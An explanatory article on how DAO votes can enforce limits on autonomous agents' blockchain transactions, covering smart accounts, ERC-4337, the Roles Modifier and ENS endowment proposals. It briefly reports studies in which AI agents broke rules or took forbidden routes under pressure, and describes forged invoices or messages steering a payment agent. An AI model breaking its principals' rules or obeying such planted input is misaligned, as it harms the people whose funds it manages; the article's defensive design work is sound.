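# How DAO votes can bind the transactions of autonomous agents

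## What does it mean for a DAO vote to bind an agent's transactions?

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by member vote and uses programs on a blockchain to carry them out, wholly or in part. Many DAOs hold shared funds, and some have delegated part of their management to agents, which are software that chooses and submits transactions without a person approving each one. A DAO vote binds an agent when any transaction that breaks the voted rules fails, whatever the agent or its operators intend. The best-known early proposal for governing AI agents through DAOs doesn't clearly meet this condition.

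### Blockchains, accounts and votes

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single company controls the record of who owns what. Ethereum also stores smart contracts, which are programs that run as written when a transaction calls them. A transaction is an instruction from an account, signed with the owner's private key, a secret number that proves where the instruction came from. According to Ethereum's guide *Transactions*, the sender then broadcasts the transaction, a computer called a validator includes it in a block, and the block later becomes final. After that, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it.

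So a mistaken payment cannot be undone. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an ordinary platform's operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised setting has no such party. This is slightly too strong, since some token issuers can freeze balances. Limits on an agent therefore have to work mostly in advance.

How far anyone can limit an agent in advance depends on the account it uses. With a plain account, only the holder of the private key can act, and they can do anything the network allows, according to Ethereum's page *Account abstraction*. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares such a key to a bearer asset, which, like cash, works for whoever has it. An agent given the key therefore controls everything in the account. A smart account is itself a contract and can check conditions before it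 acts, for example by refusing payments above some amount. Ethereum counted more than 26 million smart accounts by the spring of 2025.

DAOs use the same technology. The name became widely known in 2016 through The DAO, a venture on Ethereum that raised about $150 million, according to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. Typically, a smart contract holds the group's treasury and members vote with tokens they can buy and sell, so voting power is usually for sale too. In the basic design in Ethereum's guide *What is a DAO?*, only a vote can change the rules, and any action the code does not cover fails.

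At Nouns, a DAO the guide uses as an example, a transaction executes automatically once enough members have voted and a majority is in favour, unless the founders veto it. In other DAOs, between 5 and 20 trusted members share control of a wallet and carry out the vote by hand. Such a vote is a request to those members, and if they ignore it, nothing changes on the chain, including an agent's permissions.

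The agents also differ. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from fixed scripts, through machine-learning systems with a person still in the loop, to language models that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Each generation can do more but is harder to verify. People can prove that a rule-following bot matches its specification, but current proof methods can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Some language-model agents already control their own wallets. Luna, for instance, picked and paid the winners of a social media campaign, according to Ethereum's page *AI agents*. But the agents that DAOs have put under voted limits have mostly been conventional algorithms, including those at Aave, a lending service.

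### One payment in five steps

Suppose a DAO uses an agent to pay its contractors, and the agent is about to send one of them 990 tokens. The payment passes through five steps, called the execution pipeline, and a rule could take effect at any of them.

1. Decide. The agent picks a payee and an amount, perhaps after reading an invoice. A rule at this step is a sentence in a language model's instructions or a setting in a fixed algorithm.
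2. Build the call. Software turns the decision into the bytes that the token's contract expects. In the worked example in Ethereum's guide to transactions, the first four bytes select the function "transfer", the next 32 hold the recipient's address and the last 32 hold the amount, 990,206,452 of the token's smallest units (about 990 tokens if the token has six decimal places). A filter can inspect the call here, though raw bytes are hard to read, and people do sign calls whose effect they have misunderstood.
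3. Sign. Whoever holds the key signs the call. If a separate service holds the key, it can refuse to sign.
4. Pass the account's checks. For a plain account, the network confirms the signature and that the account can pay, and little else. A smart account runs its own code at this point.
5. Run the target contract. The token's contract moves the balance, or fails if the payer has too little. Other contracts can apply limits of their own, such as refusing a change that is too large.

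The first three steps happen on ordinary computers, so someone who controls both the agent's computer and the key can skip any of their checks. The last two happen on the chain, where nobody can skip the checks, provided the money can't leave by another route.

The most widely used design for the fourth step is *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), a standard proposed for Ethereum. The agent sends a "user operation", which describes what the account should do. Other parties, called bundlers, collect these operations and submit them to a single shared contract, the entry point. The entry point first calls each account to validate its own operation, and if validation fails, it must skip at least that operation. After validating all the operations, it calls the accounts again to carry out those that remain.

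The standard specifies when an account's check runs, but whoever writes the account decides what it checks. An account whose code only verifies a signature is no more restrictive than a plain one. Smart accounts also cost more to set up. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which creating a simple one took 381,489 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation, which users pay for), about 18 times as much as a basic transfer.

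### Advice, operators' limits and limits the chain enforces

A DAO could vote on the wording of an agent's instructions, but a language model reads those instructions along with the rest of its input and may not follow them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tests a related case, in which employees press an office assistant to break a regulation, using nine tactics such as deadline urgency and claimed managerial approval. The researchers added explicit orders to comply to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. At the two lowest levels of enforcement, averaged over the nine tactics, this raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM. In one comparison using the strongest wording, GPT-OSS complied 45% of the time, DeepSeek never complied, and only Qwen 3.5 returned to full compliance. The study did not involve a blockchain,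 but a forged invoice marked "urgent" would put similar pressure on a payment agent.

The operator (whoever runs the agent) can go further by putting a check outside the model. *AESP* (2026) contains a detailed design for one human owner. A policy engine runs eight checks on each request before signing, including checks on the amount, the permitted blockchains and the balance that would remain. It also reserves the amount in every budget at once, so that two simultaneous requests can't both spend the same remaining allowance. An agent without access to the signing key can't bypass the engine, but the person who administers it can. If that person answers to a DAO, the effect of the vote depends on their willingness to follow it.

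Code does not necessarily restrain an agent better than words do. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tested agents under rising pressure to take a forbidden route to finish a task. With no rules, violations rose from 0% at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. With a long "constitutional" prompt, there were violations in 0 of 384 episodes, compared with 22 of 384 (5.7%) with a check in local code. The agents in these two conditions also knew different amounts about the policy, so the difference can't be attributed to words versus code alone. Whether a rule is binding or advisory depends on who can get around it, and a binding rule with a gap may well stop fewer bad payments than a good prompt.

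Xia and colleagues supply notation that makes the third and strongest kind of rule precise. They write a permission policy as a function

$$\mathcal{P} : \mathcal{A} \times T \times S \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $T$ the set of transactions and $S$ the set of possible states of the blockchain. The state matters because permissions expire and budgets run down: the same payment can be fine on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday. In this notation, a rule binds if, whenever $\mathcal{P}(a,t,s)$ is "deny", submitting $t$ in state $s$ leaves the protected assets where they were. (On Ethereum a transaction that fails while running still costs its sender a fee.) A DAO vote binds the agent if it changes $\mathcal{P}$ and the chain itself evaluates $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ sits on the operator's server, the vote changes only what the operator ought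 to do.

The rule can be more complex than a cap on each payment. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), the main condition on a batch of transactions is $L \leq sV + f$. Here $L$ is the value the wallet loses without explanation, $V$ is the value it sends out, excluding approved payments, $s$ is a permitted fraction, and $f$ is a small fixed allowance. With $s$ at 1% and $f$ at \$5 (figures chosen for illustration), an agent exchanging \$1,000 of one token for another could lose up to \$15 to fees and price movements, and a trade that gave away \$200 would fail the test. A second condition, $W_{spent} + L \leq W_{max}$, caps the total over a session, because repeated acceptable losses can also empty a wallet.

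A DAO could vote on $s$, $f$ and $W_{max}$ without knowing which trades the agent will make. But the formula binds the agent only if it runs on-chain. If it runs on the operator's machine, the limit depends on the operator.

Many sensible rules can't be reduced to arithmetic. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping spending caps, approved counterparties and time windows as close to the wallet as possible, and dealing off-chain with questions such as whether an allowed payee is appropriate. A DAO's binding votes would then set the outer limits on what an agent does, and the agent's judgement within those limits would be left to advice and supervision.

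### The ETHOS proposal and what followed

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins et al., 24 December 2024) was an early proposal for DAOs to oversee AI agents. Its framework, ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), would create a global blockchain registry and sort agents into four risk tiers, from minimal to unacceptable. DAOs made up of governments, developers, auditors, ethicists and users would vote to approve high-risk agents, adjust compliance thresholds and revoke systems that fail to meet them. Experts' votes could carry more weight on questions in their own field, and the blockchain would permanently record every decision. A later survey, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), counts ETHOS among the first governance proposals with a detailed architecture specifically for autonomous agents.

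An agent in good standing would hold a "soulbound token", a certificate that its holder can't transfer. If the agent breached a standard, a smart contract would flag or revoke the certificate, restricting further deployment. Whether this strictly binds the agent's transactions depends on which contracts would require the certificate before accepting a call, which Chaffer and colleagues don't specify. If a lending contract required it, a revoked agent's transaction would fail. But one of their examples of a high-risk agent is a medical diagnostic system, whose diagnoses never pass through a blockchain. For that system, revocation is a public notice that somebody else must act on. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that the framework hasn't been empirically validated and that its parts may be incompatible in practice. They suggest pilots in fields such as finance, where a revoked certificate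 could most easily stop a transaction.

Later work added penalties and a division of powers. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) ties each agent to tokens that serve as reputation and collateral, so misconduct could automatically cost the agent its stake. DAOs of human and AI validators would settle disputes, and panels of human validators could review contested cases. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to letting an agent plan, act and judge its own work, and splits these tasks among separate branches. Doubtful cases go to a "Judicial DAO" before any irreversible action. Ruan's evidence is a design-level case study of cross-border payments. *AgentCity* (2026) moves further from the ETHOS arrangement. Its agents negotiate and vote on operating rules, which become smart contracts, while people write the unchangeable foundation and judge the consequences.

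Most of the standards that would let a DAO vote bind an agent's transactions on a live chain are unfinished. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status.

### A DAO or a single owner

All of these limits could work without a DAO, since one person can set the rules of a smart account. The argument for a DAO is that the overseer may be the problem. Chaffer and colleagues warn that central control of AI agents concentrates power, shuts out those it affects and creates single points of failure. In a DAO whose votes execute automatically, no one person can quietly raise an agent's spending cap, and anyone can see a change and the vote that authorised it. Members who pool their money can read an agent's limits before they deposit and need not take a manager's word for them. However, an attacker can read the same limits and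 stay just beneath them.

The rival argument is that a single owner can act faster than a DAO, withdrawing an agent's permission in one transaction at any hour. The documentation of Realms, a tool for running DAOs, gives a small-scale example in which a token holder who has lent voting power to an agent can take it back at any time with a single call, though that permission is to vote, not to spend. Ethereum's *ERC-8196*, a proposed standard for agents' wallets, likewise puts one asset owner in charge, and the wallet acts only on cryptographic proof that the action fits the owner's policy. A DAO has to propose and vote, and often has to wait out a compulsory delay called a timelock before the result takes effect, while an agent that is losing money goes on losing it.

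Supporters of DAOs can reply that a single owner has a single key, and a thief who steals it can loosen the rules as fast as the owner could have tightened them. The AESP design for a single owner partly addresses this by making an agent's permissions harder to widen than to narrow. Any change that widens them needs a human's authorisation, up to a fingerprint or face check. A DAO could in principle do the same, with a slow vote to widen permissions and a quick way to narrow them. But somebody would need the power to act quickly, and members would have to trust that person or committee not to misuse it.

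When an agent manages one person's own money, a DAO adds delay and seems to offer little in return. Pooled money is the harder case, because a single owner could stop the agent fastest, but without a DAO, members would have to trust that owner.

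## How does a vote change what an agent may do?

A DAO's vote changes an agent's permissions if it results in a call to the contract that stores them, made by an account with the right to change them. The calls that a proposal carries out once it passes are its payload. DAOs that vote on-chain generally use a governor, a contract that accepts proposals, counts votes and sends the payloads of passed proposals on for execution.

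### From proposal to execution

OpenZeppelin, which publishes contract code that other projects reuse, explains a standard governor in *How to set up on-chain governance*. Members might, for example, want to stop an agent from buying a particular token.

1. Submission. A member calls `propose` with the payload and a description in ordinary language. The payload lists the contracts to call, the calls themselves and any ether to send. The DAO can require proposers to have a minimum number of votes.
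2. Snapshot. After a set wait, the governor fixes each member's voting power according to token balances at that moment. Otherwise someone could vote, send the tokens to a second account and vote again.
3. Voting. Members call `castVote` to vote for, vote against or abstain. Tokens count only if their holder has delegated them to somebody, who may be the holder. The balances are in a separate contract, which the governor calls to find the weight of each vote, as *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) explains.
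4. Quorum. Enough voting power must take part, and more of it must be for than against. Most governors set the quorum at 4% of all tokens, and in the standard version votes for and abstentions both count towards it. With 100 million tokens, a proposal with 2.5 million votes for, 2 million against and 1.5 million abstentions would pass.
5. Timelock. Someone calls `queue`, which places the payload in the timelock. The wait gives members who dislike the decision time to leave before it takes effect.
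6. Execution. Someone calls `execute`, and the timelock makes the calls in the payload. Only now do the agent's permissions change.

To save storage, the governor keeps only a hash of the proposal, a short value computed from its contents. Whoever calls `queue` or `execute` has to supply the whole payload again. If they change even one address, the hash no longer matches any proposal that passed, and the call fails.

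The governor doesn't check that a proposal's description matches its payload. In 2026, members were considering a proposal at ENS, a service that lets people use names such as alice.eth in place of Ethereum addresses. A reviewer pointed out in *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO* that the proposal's text left out three new addresses, which voters could find only in the payload or the review. So members who want to know what an agent will be allowed to do have to read the payload or trust someone who has.

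### What a payload contains

A firm called karpatkey (now kpk) manages the ENS endowment, a fund worth about $65 million in July 2026. The firm's calls go through the Roles Modifier, a permission contract that forwards a call only if it fits the role the DAO has given the caller. *Self Audit* decodes an early update to the firm's role. Of the 92 calls in the payload, 28 set token approvals (permission for another contract to move the fund's tokens) and 64 changed the role.

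The first part of the pseudocode below simplifies the calls that let the manager lend through Aave. The rest uses the Roles Modifier's functions to illustrate hypothetical changes.

```
GRANT: allow lending through Aave
  WETH.approve(AavePool, unlimited)
  roles.scopeTarget(MANAGER, AavePool)
  roles.scopeFunction(MANAGER, AavePool.supply,
      credit the deposit to: the Endowment only)
  roles.scopeParameterAsOneOf(MANAGER, AavePool.supply,
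      token: DAI, USDC or WETH)

NARROW: take DAI off the list
  roles.scopeParameterAsOneOf(MANAGER, AavePool.supply,
      token: USDC or WETH)

REVOKE: end lending through Aave
  roles.revokeTarget(MANAGER, AavePool)
  WETH.approve(AavePool, 0)

REVOKE: remove the manager from the role
  roles.assignRoles(managerAccount, MANAGER, false)
```

The line about who receives credit for the deposit stops the manager from lending the endowment's money in the manager's own name. The grant does not limit the amount, so the manager could lend the fund's entire holding of a listed token. The next version of the Roles Modifier added spending limits. The approval is a separate permission stored in the token's contract, so revoking it takes a separate line.

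To bind an agent in the same way, the DAO would assign the role to the agent's address instead of the manager's. The Roles Modifier checks the caller's address and the contents of the call, regardless of whether a person, a fixed algorithm or a language model chose the call. Gnosis Guild, which makes the Roles Modifier, lists AI agents among the possible holders of a role.

### Proposal 5.12 at ENS

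The endowment's money is in a Safe, a common type of smart account. According to *Endowment initiation*, karpatkey provided the Safe and the DAO owned it. A proposal to move to the second version of the Roles Modifier, with a revised set of permissions, went to token holders on 1 July 2024. It passed, and Tally's *[EP 5.12] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* (2024) records its text and payload. (Tally is a website for voting in DAOs.)

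The new permissions let the manager trade on CoW Swap, an exchange service, selling any of 16 listed tokens for any of 7. The payload removed permission to trade on Uniswap v2, which had too little money to trade against, and to use Compound v2, a lending service that was moving to a newer version. It also set the endowment's old token approvals to zero. On-chain, a single `execTransaction` call made the endowment's Safe carry out the whole bundle.

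Before the vote, the new permission contract was already on the chain with the proposed rules loaded, and the Safe owned it. Members could compare those rules with the old ones, and the payload only had to switch the contract on. If karpatkey had kept ownership, it could have changed the rules after members approved them.

The old version of the Roles Modifier also stayed active, to avoid disrupting operations during the move. Either contract could pass a call to the Safe by itself. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of transactions that the old and new contracts allow, the manager could make any transaction in

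$$A_1 \cup A_2$$

so taking an action out of the new rules didn't forbid it if the old rules still allowed it. Setting the old approvals to zero would have closed some of these routes, since a contract can't pull tokens without an approval.

The vote that disabled the old contract came more than a year and a half later, in March 2026. Tally's *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026) received 1.22 million votes for and less than one vote against, with a quorum of 1 million. If about 220,000 of those votes had not been cast, the old contract would have remained in place despite almost no opposition. A vote to revoke an agent's permission would have to meet the same quorum.

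### Who owns the account and its permissions

Every Roles Modifier has an owner, which Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Introduction* defines as the address that can configure its roles, permissions and members. After ENS proposal 5.12, a vote could change the manager's permissions because the governor instructed the timelock, the timelock owned the Safe, and the Safe owned the Roles Modifier. If an agent's operator owns the Roles Modifier instead, a DAO vote to lower the agent's spending limit isn't binding, because the operator can ignore it or raise the limit again the next day.

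An administrator's key on the timelock has much the same effect, because the administrator can decide who may queue and execute payloads. OpenZeppelin says that a second account can hold this role while the DAO is setting up, but should promptly give it up. Members also need to check the account for other ways to spend. The reviewer of the 2026 proposal found two older permissions on the endowment's Safe that would bypass the new timelock. One was the manager's role, and the other let a small committee withdraw 30 ETH every 25 days for treasury management fees.

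katherine.eth (2026), in *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*, proposed to hand control of the endowment's Safe to the ENS Foundation, a legal entity with a board of five. A new timelock would own the Safe, only the Foundation could schedule transactions through it, and an elected Security Council could cancel them. The DAO would have no role on the new timelock. The manager's permissions would stay as members had voted them, but the right to change them would pass to the Foundation along with the Safe, so later DAO votes on them would be requests to the Foundation.

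katherine.eth defends the proposal by arguing that daily operations need an accountable legal body, and that token holders would keep the power to appoint and remove its directors. One critic replied that appointing directors isn't the same as controlling the money, and that an on-chain vote should be able to take the endowment back. If the aim is to bind whoever trades the fund, the critic is right. Removing a director changes who can tighten the manager's limits, but the limits stay the same until someone tightens them.

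### Narrower roles for automated agents

Ownership of the permission contracts can also be split between a DAO and its manager. kpk's *Unstacked* (2025) explains that daily changes to permissions aren't feasible when the managed account must approve every change to a role. The firm's solution is a second permission contract, the Sub-roles Modifier, which the manager owns. Its calls pass through the role the DAO has set.

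kpk planned to use this for automated agents. In *[BIP-842] Deploy kpk Sub-Roles architecture*, a proposal to the DAO of the exchange Balancer, one agent would claim the rewards that the treasury earns and another would swap them for ether. These are narrow, repetitive jobs that a conventional program can do. In a press release about a different product, a set of lending vaults, kpk states that its agents there are "logic-based programmes" and not AI systems.

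The agent's call has to satisfy both contracts, one after the other, so if $A_{sub}$ is what the manager allows the agent and $A_{DAO}$ is what the DAO allows the manager, the agent can make only the transactions in

$$A_{sub} \cap A_{DAO}$$

*[DRAFT] Endowment permissions to KPK Update #10* proposes the same arrangement for the ENS endowment and includes a test on a copy of the Ethereum network. The testers deliberately gave a reward-claiming role permission to transfer WETH, a token worth one ether, although the DAO's role for the manager didn't allow such transfers. The DAO's contract blocked the transfer, while an ordinary claim went through.

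So even a careless manager, or one with a stolen key, can't give an agent more permissions than the members have voted to allow. But under this arrangement the members can't set an agent's narrower limit by vote, because the manager owns the contract that stores it. If they want a particular agent never to trade, and the manager's role permits trading, they have to rely on the manager to block it or vote to narrow the manager's own role.

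### One registry for many agents

At ENS the rules apply to one account. A DAO with 40 agents, each with its own account, would need a permission contract on every account, and a vote to tighten a common rule would need a payload that changed all 40 contracts. The DAO could instead keep its rules in a shared policy registry, a single contract that every agent's transactions must be checked against.

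OpenZeppelin's AccessManager already makes a version of this possible. *Access Control*, from OpenZeppelin's documentation, describes it as a contract that stores in one place which role may call which function on which contract. If a DAO gives all 40 agents the same role, one call in a payload can remove that role's access to a function, and so every agent's. Another call, `setTargetClosed`, makes all the restricted functions on a contract fail until an administrator reopens it. OpenZeppelin supplies a module that connects a governor to an AccessManager. A mistaken vote would also affect all 40 agents, and the rules have no effect on a contract whose functions don't check that AccessManager.

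*ERC-8220* (Dudás, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a registry for AI agents. Each agent has an identifier, an owner, a type and a status, which can be Active, Suspended or Terminated. Policies are documents stored off-chain. The registry holds a link to each policy and its hash, so anyone can check that the wording hasn't changed. Once a policy is sealed, even an administrator can't edit it. The DAO can only replace it, using the `supersedePolicy` function, which keeps the old version on record. Evaluators add verdicts on whether an agent complies, with a score from 0 to 10,000 and a link to their evidence. Dudás suggests that a DAO could vote on which policies to enact.

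As with the certificates in the ETHOS proposal, none of this stops a payment unless another contract checks it. An agent marked Terminated could keep making payments from a plain account. To make the status binding, the DAO would need smart accounts that block transactions from any agent not marked Active, and control over those accounts so that an operator couldn't remove the check. A sealed policy is harder to make binding because, although the hash verifies the document's text, a smart contract can't interpret "avoid excessive risk" and apply it to a trade.

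A reply to the draft pointed out that sealing a score prevents anyone from changing it, but two evaluators may still measure different things on different scales, and an agent's owner could even have produced the score. The reply suggested recording the version of the scoring method and a hash of the inputs, and perhaps taking the median of several evaluators' scores. Dudás agreed that this was a gap. Until evaluators agree on a method, a DAO that tied spending rights to a score would delegate part of its vote to whoever did the scoring.

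Another draft, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, comes closer to enforcement. An off-chain program checks a proposed action against the registered rules and produces a cryptographic proof of the verdict, tied to one agent, one action and an expiry time. A guard contract verifies the proof before letting the action run. The rules then bind any action that has to pass through the guard.

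### Votes held off the chain

On-chain voting costs each voter a transaction fee, so many DAOs vote off-chain, usually through Snapshot, a service that counts messages members sign for free. These votes don't trigger a contract, so a person or program has to submit the result to the chain.

At Balancer, signers carried out votes by hand. Members approved or rejected a payload in an off-chain vote, and the treasury's Safe could execute it if 6 of its 11 signers agreed. Members had to trust the signers to execute what the vote had approved and nothing else. The security researcher who checked BIP-842 call by call found that one signer differed between the two blockchains where Balancer planned to execute it.

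A DAO can instead use an oracle, a service that writes outside data to a blockchain, to report the vote's result to a module on the account. The module then executes the payload. This removes the signers' discretion, but a false report could make the module execute a payload that members rejected, so members have to trust the oracle and whoever can challenge its reports.

ENS has followed an off-chain vote with a second vote on-chain. In ENS DAO's *[EP2.2.5] [Social] Selection of an ENS endowment fund manager*, members ranked three candidate firms off-chain, and a separate on-chain proposal was to set up the endowment afterwards. Members don't have to trust anyone new, but they have to vote twice and may not turn out the second time.

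Some off-chain votes change nothing on-chain. ENS members also vote on a written investment policy for the endowment, and *[6.46] [Social] 2026 Endowment Investment Policy Update* records that the 2026 version passed. The policy sets out objectives, risk parameters and constraints for the endowment's manager, a firm that can read them, answer questions about them and lose its contract with ENS. If ENS replaced the firm with an agent, the permissions set by vote would carry over unchanged, but the written policy would only be advice to the agent or its operator.

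Members might also want to vote on the agent itself, for example on how its developer trains it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that on-chain votes translate directly into code changes, but votes on an AI model that runs off-chain do not change the model directly. The survey suggests requiring developers to put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail to prove that they trained the model as members decided. However, current methods for proving this fall far short of what the most advanced models would need.

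## Where must a rule be checked to bind every transaction?

A voted rule binds an agent if every route by which the agent could move the DAO's money passes through a check of that rule, and neither the agent nor its operator can change the check. A strict check on one route achieves little if another route is open, as at ENS, where the old permission contract stayed active beside the new one. A DAO can place a check at four enforcement points.

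| Enforcement point | Whom members must trust | Information the check can use | Cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions and framework | The model or program, its operator, and any plugin that can reach the key | Everything the agent reads | No gas | Anything the agent does despite the rule, or that someone else signs with its key |
| Signing service | Whoever runs the service | The proposed call and any off-chain records | No gas, perhaps a fee | Transactions signed with another key that the account accepts |
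| Smart account | The account's code and whoever can change it | The call and the state of the chain | Gas on each of the agent's calls | Money held elsewhere, existing token approvals, other keys and modules on the account |
| Token or target contract | That contract's code and whoever controls it | The call it receives and the state of the chain | Gas on calls by the contract's users | Every token or contract without the check |

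### Checks before signing

A rule inside the agent costs no gas and can use information no contract can read, such as the invoice behind a payment. A fixed algorithm with a cap in its settings will keep to the cap until someone edits the program. A language model is less dependable because, as Algithami points out, its outputs vary between runs even on identical input. A model that obeys an instruction in a hundred tests may still break it the next time.

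Some frameworks also let the model use the wallet's private key. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to blockchain wallets through plugins. The model either controls the private keys directly or has authority to sign. A malicious plugin could then drain the wallet even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

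A signing service keeps the key away from the agent, but DAO members then have to trust whoever runs the service. Some services run their rules in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner. Kim (2026) writes in *ERC-8199* that this still "relies fully on central trust". That overstates the problem a little, since such hardware can usually prove which program it is running. But somebody chooses the program, and unless a vote controls that choice, the DAO can only ask for a change.

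Algithami also mentions schemes that divide signing power among several parties, so that a thief has to compromise more than one of them. But enough of the parties acting together could still sign a payment that members had forbidden. A signing service also can't check payments signed with keys it doesn't hold, such as a backup key on the operator's laptop that the account also accepts.

### How a smart account validates an operation

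The entry-point standard introduced earlier is now usually called ERC-4337. ERCs are Ethereum's standards for applications, and they begin as drafts. Lee (2026), in *ERC-4337: Final, Not Finished*, confirms that this one has become Final, which means that its text is settled.

Under the Ethereum proposal *ERC-4337*, the agent's software fills in a user operation with the account's address, the call to make, gas limits and a nonce, which is a counter that stops anyone from submitting the same operation twice. The software then signs a hash of the operation, the entry point's address and the blockchain's ID number, so nobody can reuse the signature on another chain.

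The entry point passes the operation to the account's `validateUserOp` function, which must confirm that the caller is an entry point the account trusts, check the signature and pay any part of the fee the account still owes. The function returns one number that combines the signature result with the earliest and latest times at which the operation is valid. The standard therefore has built-in support for expiry, but the account's developer has to add any spending cap or list of permitted contracts.

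Developers often add these limits through a session key, an extra key that gives an app or agent narrow permission for a limited time (Alchemy, *What is account abstraction*). The DAO keeps control of the account, and the agent receives only the session key.

Suppose a session key may send up to 1,000 tokens at a time to contractors on a list. When an operation signed with the key arrives, the account checks the call against the limits stored for that key. A payment of 990 tokens to a listed contractor passes, but a payment of 5,000 fails validation and the entry point doesn't execute it. Someone who steals the session key faces the same limits, although they could make many payments of 1,000 if the account has no cap on the total.

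Some checks are unsuitable for validation. Bundlers could lose money on operations that fail at the last moment, so they accept only validation code that follows restrictions on what it reads and does. They also expect it to use less than 500,000 gas. A cap stored in the account fits these restrictions, but a check that reads a price, or a policy registry shared by 40 agents, may have to run when the account executes the call. The restrictions in *ERC-7562* cover only validation, and a permission can change between validation and execution.

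Bundlers also charge for each operation's data plus 50,000 gas of overhead, compared with 21,000 gas for a basic transfer. The agent often doesn't pay this fee. According to Lee, who led the design of ZeroDev's smart account, someone else paid it for roughly 90–99% of each month's operations in the year to mid-2026.

Lee reports about 1.22 billion user operations and 62.9 million accounts that have carried out at least one. These figures are good evidence that the entry point works at scale, but we can learn little from them about limits on agents, since most of the activity came from apps that paid their users' fees. Lee found session keys useful in a narrower set of cases, where an app had an obvious sequence of steps or repeated signing had become the bottleneck. An agent that makes frequent payments seems to be one of these cases.

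### Two calls through the Roles Modifier

The Roles Modifier, which ENS uses for its endowment, checks a call when it executes. Suppose a DAO keeps its money in a Safe and votes to let an agent lend some of it. The agent's role allows one function, `supply`, on one lending pool. The token must be USDC, the pool must credit the deposit to the Safe, and the agent may lend up to 50,000 USDC a day.

The agent wants to lend 20,000 USDC. It calls `execTransactionWithRole` on the modifier, giving the pool's address, the ether to send (none), the bytes of the call, the type of call and the role it is using. The modifier's source code on Arbiscan, a site for inspecting contracts, shows that it authorises the call, records the use of any allowance, has the Safe execute the call and then finalises the record. In detail:

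1. Caller. The modifier confirms that the agent's address holds the role.
2. Target and function. It looks for the pool's address among the contracts open to the role, then compares the first four bytes of the call with the permitted functions. A contract is off limits until the DAO opens it with a call such as `scopeTarget`.
3. Arguments. It decodes the remaining bytes into separate values and applies a test to each. Gnosis Guild's *General Concepts* lists the tests. `EqualTo` compares a value with one the DAO has set, here the address of USDC. `EqualToAvatar` requires the address of the Safe itself, so it suits the account that receives credit for the deposit.
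4. Allowance. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* describes a stored balance that refills by a set amount each period, up to a maximum. The balance is 50,000, so the modifier reduces it to 30,000. It does this before the Safe acts, since otherwise the contract receiving the call might be able to call back and spend the same allowance twice.
5. Execution. The Safe calls the pool, which takes 20,000 USDC and credits the Safe.

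Later the same day, a forged message leads the agent to try to lend another 20,000 USDC and have the pool credit the agent's own address. A bug in a fixed algorithm could produce the same call. The caller, target, function, token and amount all pass, but the call fails at the third step because the credited address isn't the Safe's. The call never reaches the Safe, the allowance stays at 30,000, and the sender loses only the transaction fee.

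The Roles Modifier also handles routine payments by people. According to Gnosis Guild, every payment with the Gnosis Card, a Visa debit card, passes through this software, which enforces the cardholder's daily limit.

The DAO also has to make sure that the role doesn't let the agent change its own permissions. At ENS, the Safe owns the modifier, so the modifier accepts changes that come from the Safe. If the agent's role allowed it to make the Safe call the modifier, the agent could raise its own allowance with a call that passed every check. Calls from the Safe to itself are similarly dangerous, because they can add new owners or modules. So is a "delegatecall", which runs another contract's code as though it were the Safe's own. Members reviewing a payload should look for these permissions before they consider the size of any cap.

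### Routes around the account

Even a perfectly written role covers only the calls that go through the modifier. Transactions can bypass the modifier through old token approvals or other modules on the same Safe, and ENS has had to deal with both.

An Ethereum upgrade known as EIP-7702 lets a plain account adopt a smart account's code while keeping its address. The account's original private key keeps full control, so an agent that holds it can also ignore every limit in the new code. In the draft *EIP-7851*, Guo and Consigny (2024) propose a way to stop the original key from sending transactions. They acknowledge that the disabled key could still approve spending of some tokens. These tokens have a "permit" function, which lets an owner approve spending with a signed message, and they check the signature themselves. For now, a DAO that uses such an account should give its agent a session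 key and keep the original key away from both the agent and its operator.

*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to lend out part of an account's authority. The account authorises a contract called a Delegation Manager. An agent with a delegation (a permission to do certain things for the account) sends it to the manager along with a call. The manager checks the delegation and, if it is valid, has the account carry out the call. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier stage, in which an app asks a wallet for a permission and the wallet's user approves or rejects the request. In MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions*, for example, a user can let an app spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month.

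Both standards are still drafts, and neither enforces a spending cap by itself. ERC-7710 defines one function and leaves the conditions to each manager, while ERC-7715 leaves enforcement to the wallet. Because a DAO has no single user to approve a request on a screen, it would probably have little use for ERC-7715. It could use ERC-7710 if votes controlled both the account and the manager's settings, but the limits would apply only to calls made through the manager.

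Kim's ERC-8199, also a draft, instead limits how much money the agent can reach. The DAO would send a budget to a separate smart wallet. The agent could act from that wallet during a set period, but would have no rights over the main account. The DAO could withdraw the money or remove the agent at any time. Optional checker contracts could examine each call before and after it runs. If all of those checks failed, the agent could lose no more than the budget. Kim advises against using token approvals to fund the wallet, because they would reconnect it to the main account.

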